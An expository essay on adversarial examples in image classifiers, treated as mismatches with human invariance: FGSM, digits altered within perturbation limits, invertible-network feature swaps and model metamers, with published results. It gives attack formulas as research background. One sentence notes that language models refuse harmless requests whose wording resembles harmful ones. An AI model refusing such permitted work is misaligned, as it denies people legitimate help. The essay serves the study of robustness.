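# Adversarial vulnerability as a failure to share human invariances

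## What it means to share an invariance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would answer as before. The best-known examples are photographs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject with a picture of a panda, which a network identifies correctly. An attacker then makes a small, carefully computed change to the pixels, and the network identifies the picture as something else, although a person cannot see the difference.

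Adversarial vulnerability is usually described in terms of how small the change to a picture is, but it can also be described in terms of which pictures count as the same. People treat the two pandas as the same picture, and the network does not. On this view, the network fails because it separates "same" from "different" in other places than people do, and small changes matter mainly because they are an easy way to produce pictures that people regard as the same. To judge this view, we need to know what "the same" means for a network and for a person.

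### Classifiers, representations and attacks

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of pixel values, $x$, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces a score for every label. The numbers that the intermediate layers produce are the network's representation of the image. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network mislabels example images.

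An attacker can run the same procedure on the image and leave the weights alone. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, a classifier for everyday photographs. For every pixel value in a picture of a panda they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the cost, and then moved it by a fixed small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

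$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the cost, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\eta$ the change to the image. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.007, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. With this change, GoogLeNet labelled the panda a gibbon. They explain the error by noting that if a model adds up $n$ pixel values with weights of average size $m$, changing each value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. A large photograph has well over a hundred thousand such values.

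Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images as well as clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues computed half the training loss on clean images and half on attacked versions, which they continually regenerated against the current weights. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at about 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from perturbing images in the worst-case direction. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on clean images. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) reports results for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack from 0% to 50.92% but lowered its accuracy on clean images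 from 94.94% to 80.77%.

### Same label, same representation, same look

A function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

Let $T$ shift a photograph $x$ one pixel to the left, and let $f$ name the animal in it. A good $f$ gives the same name after the shift, so $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. GoogLeNet's naming is not invariant to adding the adversarial perturbation $\eta$. However, the equation doesn't specify what kind of output $f$ gives, and that choice affects which inputs count as the same.

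If $f$ outputs a label, the system treats $x$ as the same as every input that gets the same label, which is the set $\{x' : f(x') = f(x)\}$. This set is enormous. If $x$ is classified as a panda, for example, the set contains every picture that the network classifies as a panda, from any angle and in any light.

If $f$ delivers a representation, the set shrinks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, call its members "identically represented inputs": for a network $m$, all $x'$ with $m(x') = m(x)$. Since the network computes its label from the representation, two inputs with the same representation always get the same label. The reverse does not hold, because photographs of two different pandas can share a label and differ widely inside the network. Exact equality is hard to reach in practice, so Nanda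 and colleagues accept a near match:

$$\frac{\lVert m(x') - m(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert m(x) \rVert_2} \le \delta$$

for some small $\delta$.

For people there is no function to read off. One can only ask them whether two things look the same, and the relation they report behaves differently from sharing a label. Suppose that a viewer notices a difference in brightness only when it reaches three units. Lay out a row of grey patches with brightness 100, 102, 104 and so on up to 200. Each patch looks the same as its neighbours. The first and the third already look different, and the two ends of the row are plainly dark and light. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, describe the same thing happening with paint chips in a hardware shop. In logical terms "looks the same" is not transitive: $x$ can look the same as $y$, and $y$ the same as $z$, while $x$ and $z$ look different. "Has the same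 label" is transitive, because equality is. It therefore sorts all inputs into separate bins, each input in exactly one. "Looks the same" gives every input its own neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods overlap. (The near match within $\delta$ has this trouble too, since two small steps can add up to a large one.)

A classifier that must call each grey patch in the row dark or light can obey the rule "give the same label to any two images that look the same" only by giving the whole row one label. If it uses both labels, the label has to switch somewhere along the row, and the patches on either side of the switch look the same. This argument is related to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which one grain never makes the difference between a heap and no heap. The puzzle arises because a word that applies to one member of such a series seems bound to apply to the next, a property that the Stanford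 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) calls "tolerance".

So the rule needs a restriction. Goodfellow and colleagues limited their expectation of a stable answer to problems "with well-separated classes". A clear photograph of a panda is far from where anyone would draw the border between pandas and gibbons, so it is reasonable to demand that small changes leave its label the same. It is not reasonable to demand this of an image near a real border.

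Not every philosopher accepts this description of the grey row. Graff (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, held that looking the same is transitive, since it seems a truism that if two things look the same, then the way they look is the same. On that view, at least one pair of neighbours in the row must look different. Chuard and Corry answer that a weaker truism (if two patches look the same and one looks red, so does the other) is compatible with non-transitivity, because three neighbouring patches can all look red while the outer two look different from each other. This dispute is about how things appear, whereas experiments on adversarial examples mostly record what people can tell apart or how they label it. Whichever side is right, a viewer with limited ability to detect differences will miss small steps and notice large ones.

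### Which people, doing what, for how long

Whether people count two images as the same also depends on the question they are asked. The ImageNet collection, which researchers use to train many classifiers, has 1,000 labels, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". For a test with ordinary viewers, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) merged some of these into six broad labels, including dog, cat and spider, because typical people may not know the breeds. Replacing one breed of retriever with another doesn't change the answer to "cat or dog?", but it does change the answer for a breeder asked to name the breed.

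In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked which was more like, for example, a cat. The photograph might not contain a cat. The alterations changed pixel values by between 2 and 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and a person naming the object would dismiss them as noise. People still tended to choose the version that networks rated as more cat-like. The effect was a few percentage points, but it appeared in three experiments with nearly 400 participants each. People treat the two images as the same when asked what they show, but slightly differently when asked which is more like a cat.

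Which images people can tell apart also depends on how long they look. Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, and they confuse images they could tell apart with more time. Alterations designed to make networks choose the wrong animal also made these viewers more likely to choose it. It is less clear how much of this effect is due to the short viewing time. When Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial change and 8.9% with the same change turned upside down. The alterations in these tests were large, and some of the errors may have occurred because they covered the parts of the picture that identify the animal.

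People also differ from one another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports 116,715 trials in which 246 participants judged images generated to lie on the borders between a network's labels, and different people gave varied answers. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that how often people agreed with networks on adversarial images varied greatly between participants and depended on which answers the experimenter let them choose from. The claim that a model does not share the human invariance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the people, the task and the viewing conditions. Omitting these does little harm for a panda in good light, since nearly everyone would agree on what it is.

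### From blind spots to shared invariances

The human standard was there from the start, as an assumption. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial examples", expected a good network to withstand small changes on the ground that such changes cannot alter what kind of object an image shows. They then searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier give a label $l$ of their choice:

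$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports such changes for every image tested. In one set, the network classified every altered photograph as "ostrich", though the photographs were hard to distinguish from the originals.

Two results with handwritten digits bear directly on which images people and networks treat as the same. When heavy random noise made the digits hardly readable to people, a network still classified about half of them correctly. An adversarial change about a sixteenth as large left the digits easy for people to read but reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples built against one network also caused errors on 20.3% of digits in a second network of a different size, while larger random noise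 caused none. This transfer suggests that the failures were not accidents of a single training run.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted the criticism from classifiers' answers to the concepts behind them. They wrote that classifiers that do well on ordinary test images "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They found this especially troubling because researchers had been using distances between images inside a network to approximate how different the images look to people, yet images with no visible difference could correspond to entirely different classes in the network's representation.

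Two papers led by Vedant Nanda made the vocabulary of invariance prominent. In one, Nanda and colleagues start from existing methods for defending networks against attack, which in their view all "try to model a certain type of human invariance" and make the network learn it. Their own condition goes from the network to people: if $g_{\text{model}}(x) \approx g_{\text{model}}(x')$, then $g_{\text{human}}(x) \approx g_{\text{human}}(x')$ should also hold, where $g$ is the representation in each. They summarized the thesis on a 2023 conference slide: "Lack of human-like invariances => Models fail in unexpected ways!" In the other paper, on measuring robustness, they observe that most work in the field implicitly uses a human as the reference model, and propose that any second network could serve as the reference instead.

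Nanda and colleagues point out that one system can share another's invariances without the reverse being true. In their extreme case, a model gives the same output for every input, so it shares all the invariances of every other system, including people. Such a model is useless, and people share almost none of its invariances. To resemble people, a model must therefore share their invariances and have invariances that people share. A model that ignores changes people see fails the second requirement, which is called over-invariance.

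### The thesis in four premises

Put as an argument, the thesis needs four claims, and each can fail without the others.

1. For the task at hand, people's judgment of which inputs count as the same is the right standard.
2. Adversarial examples are inputs on which model and people part over this.
3. The difference lies in what the model's representation keeps and discards, not only in its final decision.
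4. Bringing the two closer reduces the model's vulnerability.

Elsayed and colleagues dispute the first two. In their view, adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake, which is not the same as a departure from human opinion. If the task is to say whether a number is prime, there is a correct answer, and people in a hurry judge it unreliably. A definition based on human judgment would also make it logically impossible to fool a human. The objection is good in principle, but it changes little for naming objects in photographs, because the same researchers count an altered image as misclassified when the output differs from the label people gave the original. The objection is stronger when a model uses real patterns that people cannot see.

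The demand for invariance can sometimes be justified without mentioning people. Goodfellow and colleagues begin by arguing that no sensible classifier should react to a change smaller than the camera or file format can record. This argument covers their panda image but not their digits, where each pixel could change by a quarter of its full range. For the digits, they rely on the fact that people can still read them without difficulty. When a change is larger than the sensor's precision, somebody has to decide that it is irrelevant, and in vision people have nearly always made that decision.

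Premise 3 is the thesis's most substantial claim about how networks work. Suppose a network gives different labels to an image of a panda and a slightly altered copy. If its representations of the two images are nearly identical, the fault lies in the last step, and a better final layer might fix it. If the representations are already far apart, the network has treated the difference as important well before assigning a label. Simpler models can be vulnerable without any such intermediate representations. A logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s by one weighted sum of the pixels went from a 1.6% error rate to 99% under the attack that Goodfellow and colleagues devised. Nothing in that model resembles a concept, and its failure can be explained without reference to human vision, because many small pixel changes add up to a large change in the sum. This explanation is compatible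 with the thesis, which concerns the changes a model should ignore, but the two suggest different repairs.

Adversarial training is the obvious evidence for premise 4, because it teaches a network one invariance that people have, and the network then resists attack better. But the network learns to ignore only changes of a certain kind up to a certain size, and it is tested on changes of much the same kind. Nanda and colleagues call invariance to irrelevant changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness, because the answers must also be correct. Adversarial training does not show that making a network more like people in other respects, such as which images it finds similar, would also make it harder to fool.

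## Too sensitive and too invariant: the two ways to differ from people

A model can differ from people in two ways when an image is altered. It can change its answer when people see no relevant change, or keep its answer when people see that the image now shows something else.

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **People see no relevant change** | Shared invariance: a photograph of a panda moves one pixel to the left, and the model still answers "panda" | Over-sensitivity: an attacker adds a faint computed pattern to the panda, and the model answers "gibbon" |
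| **People see a relevant change** | Over-invariance: an attacker turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and the model still answers "3" | Shared sensitivity: someone replaces the 3 with an ordinary 5, and the model answers "5" |

The altered 3 comes from work by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Most attacks look for over-sensitivity, but a model that groups images as people do has to avoid both faults. If $O(x)$ is the label people give to $x$ and $f(x)$ the model's label, it has to meet two conditions:

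$$O(x) = O(x') \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x') \qquad \text{and} \qquad O(x) \neq O(x') \Rightarrow f(x) \neq f(x')$$

Making a model's answers more stable can help it ignore changes that people ignore, but can only make it worse at responding to changes that matter to people. Language models are too invariant in this way when they refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles that of a harmful one.

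A single image can illustrate either fault, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose an image of a 3 is altered until people read it as a 5, but the model still answers "3". Compared with the original image, this shows too much invariance, because the model's answer stayed the same when people's changed. The altered image also shows too much sensitivity when compared with a clean 5 that the model gets right, since the model gives different answers to two images that people read as the same digit. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced "invariance-based" adversarial examples and pointed out this equivalence, which holds as long as there is no limit on the size of the change.

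*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses an artificial task to show that the choice of starting point matters when testing a model. Points lie on one of two spheres around the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. The classifier decides which sphere a point is on by computing its distance from the centre, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is right on nearly 100% of ordinary test points. Ignoring coordinates can only make it underestimate the distance, so its only possible error is to call an outer point "inner". An attacker who starts on the outer sphere can exploit the classifier's over-sensitivity by moving a point along that sphere, shifting its length into the ignored coordinates, until the answer flips. An attacker who starts on the inner sphere can exploit its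 over-invariance by stretching the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, while the answer stays "inner". A tester who started only from inner points and looked only for changed answers would find no fault in the classifier.

### Changing the picture while the scores stay fixed

Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, so it is hard to find out what a given network ignores. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by building an invertible network, which discards nothing before its final step. Each image produces a different set of output numbers, and running the network backwards on those numbers recovers the image. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, the network takes in 784 numbers and outputs 784. Ten of the outputs, $z_s$, are scores for the ten digits, and the network chooses the digit with the highest score. The other 774, $z_n$, do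 not affect this choice.

The attack takes two images, $a$ and $b$, keeps the scores of $a$, adds the remaining numbers of $b$, and runs the network $F$ backwards:

$$x_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(a),\, z_n(b)\big)$$

The new image looks like $b$, but the network gives it exactly the same scores as $a$. If $a$ is a 3 and $b$ is a 7, a person sees a 7, while the network classifies it as a 3 with the same confidence as it did $a$. With photographs, too, the object in the picture changed while all 1,000 ImageNet scores stayed fixed.

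This network was about as accurate as its contemporaries, mislabelling 29.5% of ImageNet test photographs, against 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18, two standard networks. Invertibility wasn't the cause either, because a step-by-step search produced similar images, with approximately matching scores, for ResNet-152, which cannot run backwards. The paper reports no test with viewers, so its claim that people would see a different object rests on the printed examples.

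A separate classifier that received only the 774 unused numbers, $z_n$, misread 0.34% of test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% that the network itself misread. The network's decision therefore ignores information that is enough to identify nearly every digit. This complicates the premise that models and people differ in what the representation keeps and discards, because this network's representation keeps everything and the fault lies in which part of it the decision uses.

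Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss. For each training image, it equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once some feature predicts the labels well, $p$ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0, so also using other features would barely reduce the loss, even if people consider those features essential. They demonstrated this by adding to each training digit a single pixel whose position gave away the label. A standard ResNet learned to classify these images without error, but when they removed the pixel, it misread 73.8% of the digits.

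Their remedy adds a second classifier, $q$, which tries to predict the label from $z_n$ while the network learns to prevent it:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\; -\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) \;+\; \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)$$

Here $\theta$ are the network's weights and $\phi$ those of the second classifier. If $z_n$ contains no information about the label, then everything relevant to the label must affect the scores. After this training, swapping $z_n$ changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was, and the error on ordinary test digits stayed the same. On the digits with the missing pixel, the invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. (Jacobsen and colleagues report a larger gain, of up to 38 points, but they measure it against the ResNet.) Even on these simple images, the training did not remove all information about the label from $z_n$. The second classifier's error rose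 to 27.7%, so it still classified about 72% of digits correctly from $z_n$, when guessing would give 10%. The proof that the method works assumes that $z_n$ contains no information about the label.

### Turning an 8 into a 3 within the limit

The 2018 attack had no limit on how much it could change an image. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether an attack could change what people see while staying within $\epsilon$, the small distance within which a defence is supposed to keep the model's answer fixed. They used MNIST digits and measured distance either by the number of pixels changed or by the largest change to any one pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

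To alter an 8, the program takes training digits with other labels, rotates, shifts, shears and resizes them, and picks the version closest to the 8, such as a 3. It groups the pixels where the two differ into regions and tries every combination of regions. It then uses an image-generating model to help choose the combination that looks most like a real 3. Successful alterations changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, rather than how many pixels can change, the program blends the 8 towards the 3 until the changes reach 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. None of this uses a classifier, so the same images can test every model.

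Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label. The program's alterations succeeded on 55% of digits when it changed a few pixels strongly, on 21% when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, and on 37% when that limit was 0.4. The hand-made alterations succeeded on 26% and 88% at those two limits. The 55% figure is uncertain, because the published counts for that attack add up to 107 images out of 100, and the text of the 2019 version gives 48%.

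The next table compares six models on two measures. Robust accuracy is the share of digits that a model labels correctly under ordinary attacks, counting the original label as correct. Agreement is the share of successfully altered digits for which the model gives the same new label as people do. ABS models compare an image with what a learned model of each digit could generate.

| Model | Few pixels: robust accuracy | Few pixels: agreement with people | Limit 0.3 per pixel: robust accuracy | Limit 0.3 per pixel: agreement with people |
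|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Defence against few-pixel changes | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| Adversarial training, limit on total change | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, limit of 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |

The undefended network, which fails every ordinary attack, agrees with people most often, while the two models with high robust accuracy at 0.3 never agree with them. The models in between follow this pattern only loosely. Only 21 altered digits succeeded at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. Tramèr and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training one architecture repeatedly with limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training limit, the less often the network agreed with people.

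They also tested a defence whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter the model's answer. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people only 63% of the time. It matched them on 12% of the hand-made digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same even for some altered digits that people now read differently.

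### Why one limit cannot serve both purposes

The conflict follows from the definitions. Suppose that a model gives the same answer everywhere within distance $\epsilon$ of an image $x$, and that people give a different label to some image $x'$ inside that distance:

$$f(x') = f(x), \qquad O(x') \neq O(x), \qquad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The model gives the same answer at $x$ and $x'$, but $O(x)$ and $O(x')$ differ, so the model is wrong on at least one of the two inputs. This argument also holds for models that aren't neural networks.

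A defence that keeps the answer fixed under any change of up to 25 pixels causes an error on the 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. If the model answers "3" to the original, it must also answer "3" to the 5. Lowering the limit to 19 removes the conflict for this pair, but the defence then offers no protection against 20 stray specks in the corner of the image, which would not make anyone doubt that it shows a 3. Both changes alter 20 pixels, so any limit that covers the specks also covers the change that turns the 3 into a 5. The right limit also varies from digit to digit, and Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others.

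Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over a goldfinch, and added random noise of the same total size to the original photograph. People can't see the noise, but the pineapple changes what the picture shows. In 2020 they thought the conflict was not yet apparent on photographs, because no model could withstand changes large enough to matter. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found it at the standard limit for CIFAR-10, where each pixel may change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Their best model resisted attack on 73.71% of test images and failed on the other 2,629. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these failures, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. They estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test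 set, assuming people correctly label every image the model did. The estimate is rough because the raters were few and knew the project.

In 39% of the 727 cases, most human raters made the same "mistake" as the model. These images belong in the lower right cell of the table of four combinations, because the attack changed both what people saw and the model's answer. The standard test still counts them as model failures, even though the model agreed with most raters.

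Over-invariance also occurs in networks trained without defences. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a photograph of a goose and moved it step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier, choosing at each step a direction that left the network's confidence almost unchanged. An ordinary ResNet-50 still classified the picture as a goose with very high confidence when it looked like the dog. Taken alone, the last image is also a conventional adversarial example, a dog with small changes that the network mislabels. The new finding is that the network's confidence stays high along the whole straight line from goose to dog. They also measured average confidence in the original label across triangles spanned by an original image and two such end points. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for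 ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a network of a different design, so its effect on photographs seems to depend on the network.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested larger changes, which turned CIFAR-10 objects into coloured noise while the model kept its original answer with full confidence. A second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, recognized only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap. Adversarial training did not help, but the attack already succeeded almost every time, so the test could not have shown any harm from the training. These images are weaker evidence of over-invariance than the altered digits, because people see no other object in them and a classifier without a "none of these" option has to choose one of its labels. Tramèr and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring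 that people give the altered image a new, definite label.

### Would a better distance remove the conflict?

If the limit used a distance that put the 20 specks close to the 3 and the new stroke far away, instead of counting pixels, it could allow the specks and exclude the stroke. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with people is as hard as solving the whole classification task. A distance is aligned in this sense if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could store one example of each digit and give every new image the label of the nearest example, without ever being wrong.

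The proof applies only to a perfect distance, under which any two 3s, however differently written, are closer together than any 3 and any 5. A defence needs just a region around each image that contains many harmless changes and no change of label. Distances learned from human judgments of similarity are meant to provide such regions, and they can reduce the conflict but not end it.

A definition can also remove the conflict. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts an altered image as adversarial only if a human would still put it in the original class, so an 8 that has become a 3 doesn't count. This makes testing harder, because somebody has to check what the altered images show. When Bartoldson and colleagues checked their 2,629 images and removed the 727 that failed this check, their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

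A better limit would not have removed all the over-invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found. On digits altered by 0.3 or more, even networks trained with a limit of only 0.2 matched people's labels less often than the undefended network did. The derivation doesn't predict this, since those digits lie outside the region where training required a constant answer. Their explanation, similar to the one Jacobsen and colleagues gave for cross-entropy, is that the data let a model succeed with the wrong features. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel hardly affect that number. A model that relies on it will be accurate and stable on the test set but won't respond when the digit's shape changes. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make such features less useful by also rotating and shifting the digits during training. The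 resulting networks matched people's labels more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

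## Images that look the same to a model: testing which invariances are shared

The altered digits in the last section show that a model's answer can stay the same when people's answers change, but they don't show where inside the network the relevant difference is lost. To find out, researchers pick one layer and build a new image whose activations at that layer (the numbers the layer outputs) match those of a reference photograph. They then ask people what the new image shows.

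Such an image is a metamer of the photograph for that model. The word comes from research on colour vision. The human eye has three types of colour sensor, so two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if each type responds equally to both.

### Building a metamer

The procedure in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) starts with a reference image, such as a photograph of an elephant.

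1. Run the photograph through the network and record its activations $A$ at the chosen layer.
2. Start a second image as random noise and record its activations $A'$ at the same layer.
3. Compute how each pixel of the second image should change to bring $A'$ closer to $A$, and take a small step in that direction, leaving the network's weights alone.
4. Repeat this 24,000 times.
5. Show the result to people and ask what it is.

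The search minimizes the mismatch between the two sets of activations, relative to the size of the first:

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

This search can change the image by any amount, whereas most adversarial attacks must keep the change small. The formula has no term for whether the image looks like an elephant. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of randomly paired images matched each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

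In a network that passes information strictly forwards, two images that produce the same activations at one layer also match at every later layer, including the final scores. They can still differ at earlier layers. If a picture of an elephant and a patch of noise first match at the tenth layer, the network has lost the information that distinguishes them by that point, and later layers cannot recover it.

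People only had to put the metamer in the same category as the photograph, not find the two indistinguishable. They might notice a difference in the background that is irrelevant to naming the object, and it would be unfair to count this against a network trained only to name objects.

### What people recognized

In the image test, people saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as elephant, bicycle or oven. They categorized unaltered photographs correctly at least about 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

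Feather and colleagues tested ten networks, five of them trained on unusually large collections of images. About 20 people judged the images for each group of five. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognized them. For all ten networks, people's recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones. Many late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The networks still classified these images as accurately as the photographs.

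The result was similar for sound. Two networks had learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second recording. Listeners chose the word from a list of 793, and their accuracy dropped sharply for metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues then tried to make the image metamers more recognizable by changing the networks or the search.

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of metamers |
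|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Some gain at intermediate layers, but close to guessing at the last ones |
| Training on pictures with altered textures, so that the network relies more on shape | None |
| Adding random noise to the training images | Much less than adversarial training with changes of the same size |
| Adversarial training | A clear gain in all five networks, though late metamers stayed harder to recognize than photographs |
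| Smoothing the image inside the network before each reduction in its resolution | A large gain at intermediate layers, little at the last ones |
| Making the search prefer smooth images | A gain, but smaller than from adversarial training |

Adversarial training might not have helped, since on handwritten digits it had made networks less responsive to changes that people see. The two results are compatible because the altered digits were close to the originals, while metamers start from noise and can end up far from any photograph.

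### Invariances peculiar to one network

Other networks generally failed to recognize late metamers from a standard ResNet-50, which suggests that these metamers don't simply expose a difference between human vision and machine vision in general. The more often other networks recognized a layer's metamers, the more often people did too. This correlation was strong across 219 layers of various image networks and across 144 layers of sound networks.

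So each network ignores differences that affect other networks, even ones trained on the same photographs. Adversarial training made a network's metamers more recognizable to other networks and to people, which Feather and colleagues take as a sign that it removes some of the invariances specific to that network. Ordinary adversarial examples seem less specific to one network, since some of those that Szegedy and colleagues built against one network also caused errors in another.

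People might have private invariances too. Nobody can build a metamer for a particular person, because that would require access to the activations in that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that private invariances are not inevitable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks. This shows that a recognition system can have fewer private invariances, but it doesn't show how many a person has.

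If private invariances are the problem, matching several networks at once should help, because it rules out images that only one network confuses with an elephant. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by switching to a different network every ten steps of a 40,000-step search. Metamers from the late layers of a group of four convolutional networks, which scan an image with small local filters, remained recognizable, as did those from a group of adversarially trained convolutional networks. On average, other networks gave 42% of the late-layer metamers the intended label, whereas earlier experiments had usually stayed below 20%. Groups of transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other directly, did worse. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking metamers that other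 networks often mislabelled.

Lukas and colleagues used only networks to judge whether images were recognizable. They relied on Feather and colleagues' finding that network recognition correlates with human recognition for metamers of single networks. That correlation may be weaker for images built to satisfy several networks, particularly if the networks used to judge the images resemble the ones used to build them. A recognizable group metamer also doesn't show that any network in the group shares human invariances, since each network still has unrecognizable metamers of its own.

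### Many images match, and the search returns one

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and ResNet-50's second-to-last layer outputs 2,048, so a great many images can produce nearly the same output. People judge only the ones that the search happens to find.

The search method can change which image a viewer compares with the reference, even when the model's invariances stay the same. For example, suppose a layer outputs the average of two pixels. If the reference pixels are 0.8 and 0.2, the output is 0.5, and any two values that add up to 1 match it exactly. A search that starts at 0.5 and 0.3 and raises both pixels equally stops at 0.6 and 0.4, a faint contrast. Also favouring smooth images gives 0.5 and 0.5, a uniform grey. Maximizing the distance from the reference instead gives 0 and 1, a reversed pattern of black and white.

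Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, started from a second photograph instead of noise. With $R$ as the output of the layer before the last, they looked for a change $\delta$ to the starting photograph $x_1$ that would bring its representation close to that of a target photograph $x_2$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

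The result still looked much like the starting photograph with a standard ResNet-50, but it looked like the target with an adversarially trained one, even when the target showed a kind of object absent from the training data. Engstrom and colleagues supported this with example images rather than a test with viewers. The adversarially trained network seems much closer to human perception here than in the results of Feather and colleagues, whose viewers still failed to recognize many of the metamers from its late layers. Other researchers had obtained recognizable images even from late layers of standard networks by biasing the search toward natural-looking images.

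Nanda and colleagues traced such conflicts to the search. They wrote the loss with an added term $\mathcal{R}$, weighted by $\lambda$, where $g$ is the network's representation, $x_t$ the target and $x$ the image under construction:

$$\frac{\lVert g(x_t) - g(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert g(x_t) \rVert_2} + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

They compared using no added term, a term that favours smooth and natural-looking images, and a term that favours images that look different from the target. The third used LPIPS, a metric that estimates from a network's activations how different two images look to people. They liken the results to controversial stimuli, which are images built so that two systems disagree about them.

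They measure alignment as the share of finished images that look closer to the target than to the noise the search started from. Because measuring this with people is expensive, they use LPIPS to make the comparison for the following results.

| Network | No added term | Term favouring natural-looking images | Term favouring a different look |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard, ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
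| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 79% | 0% |
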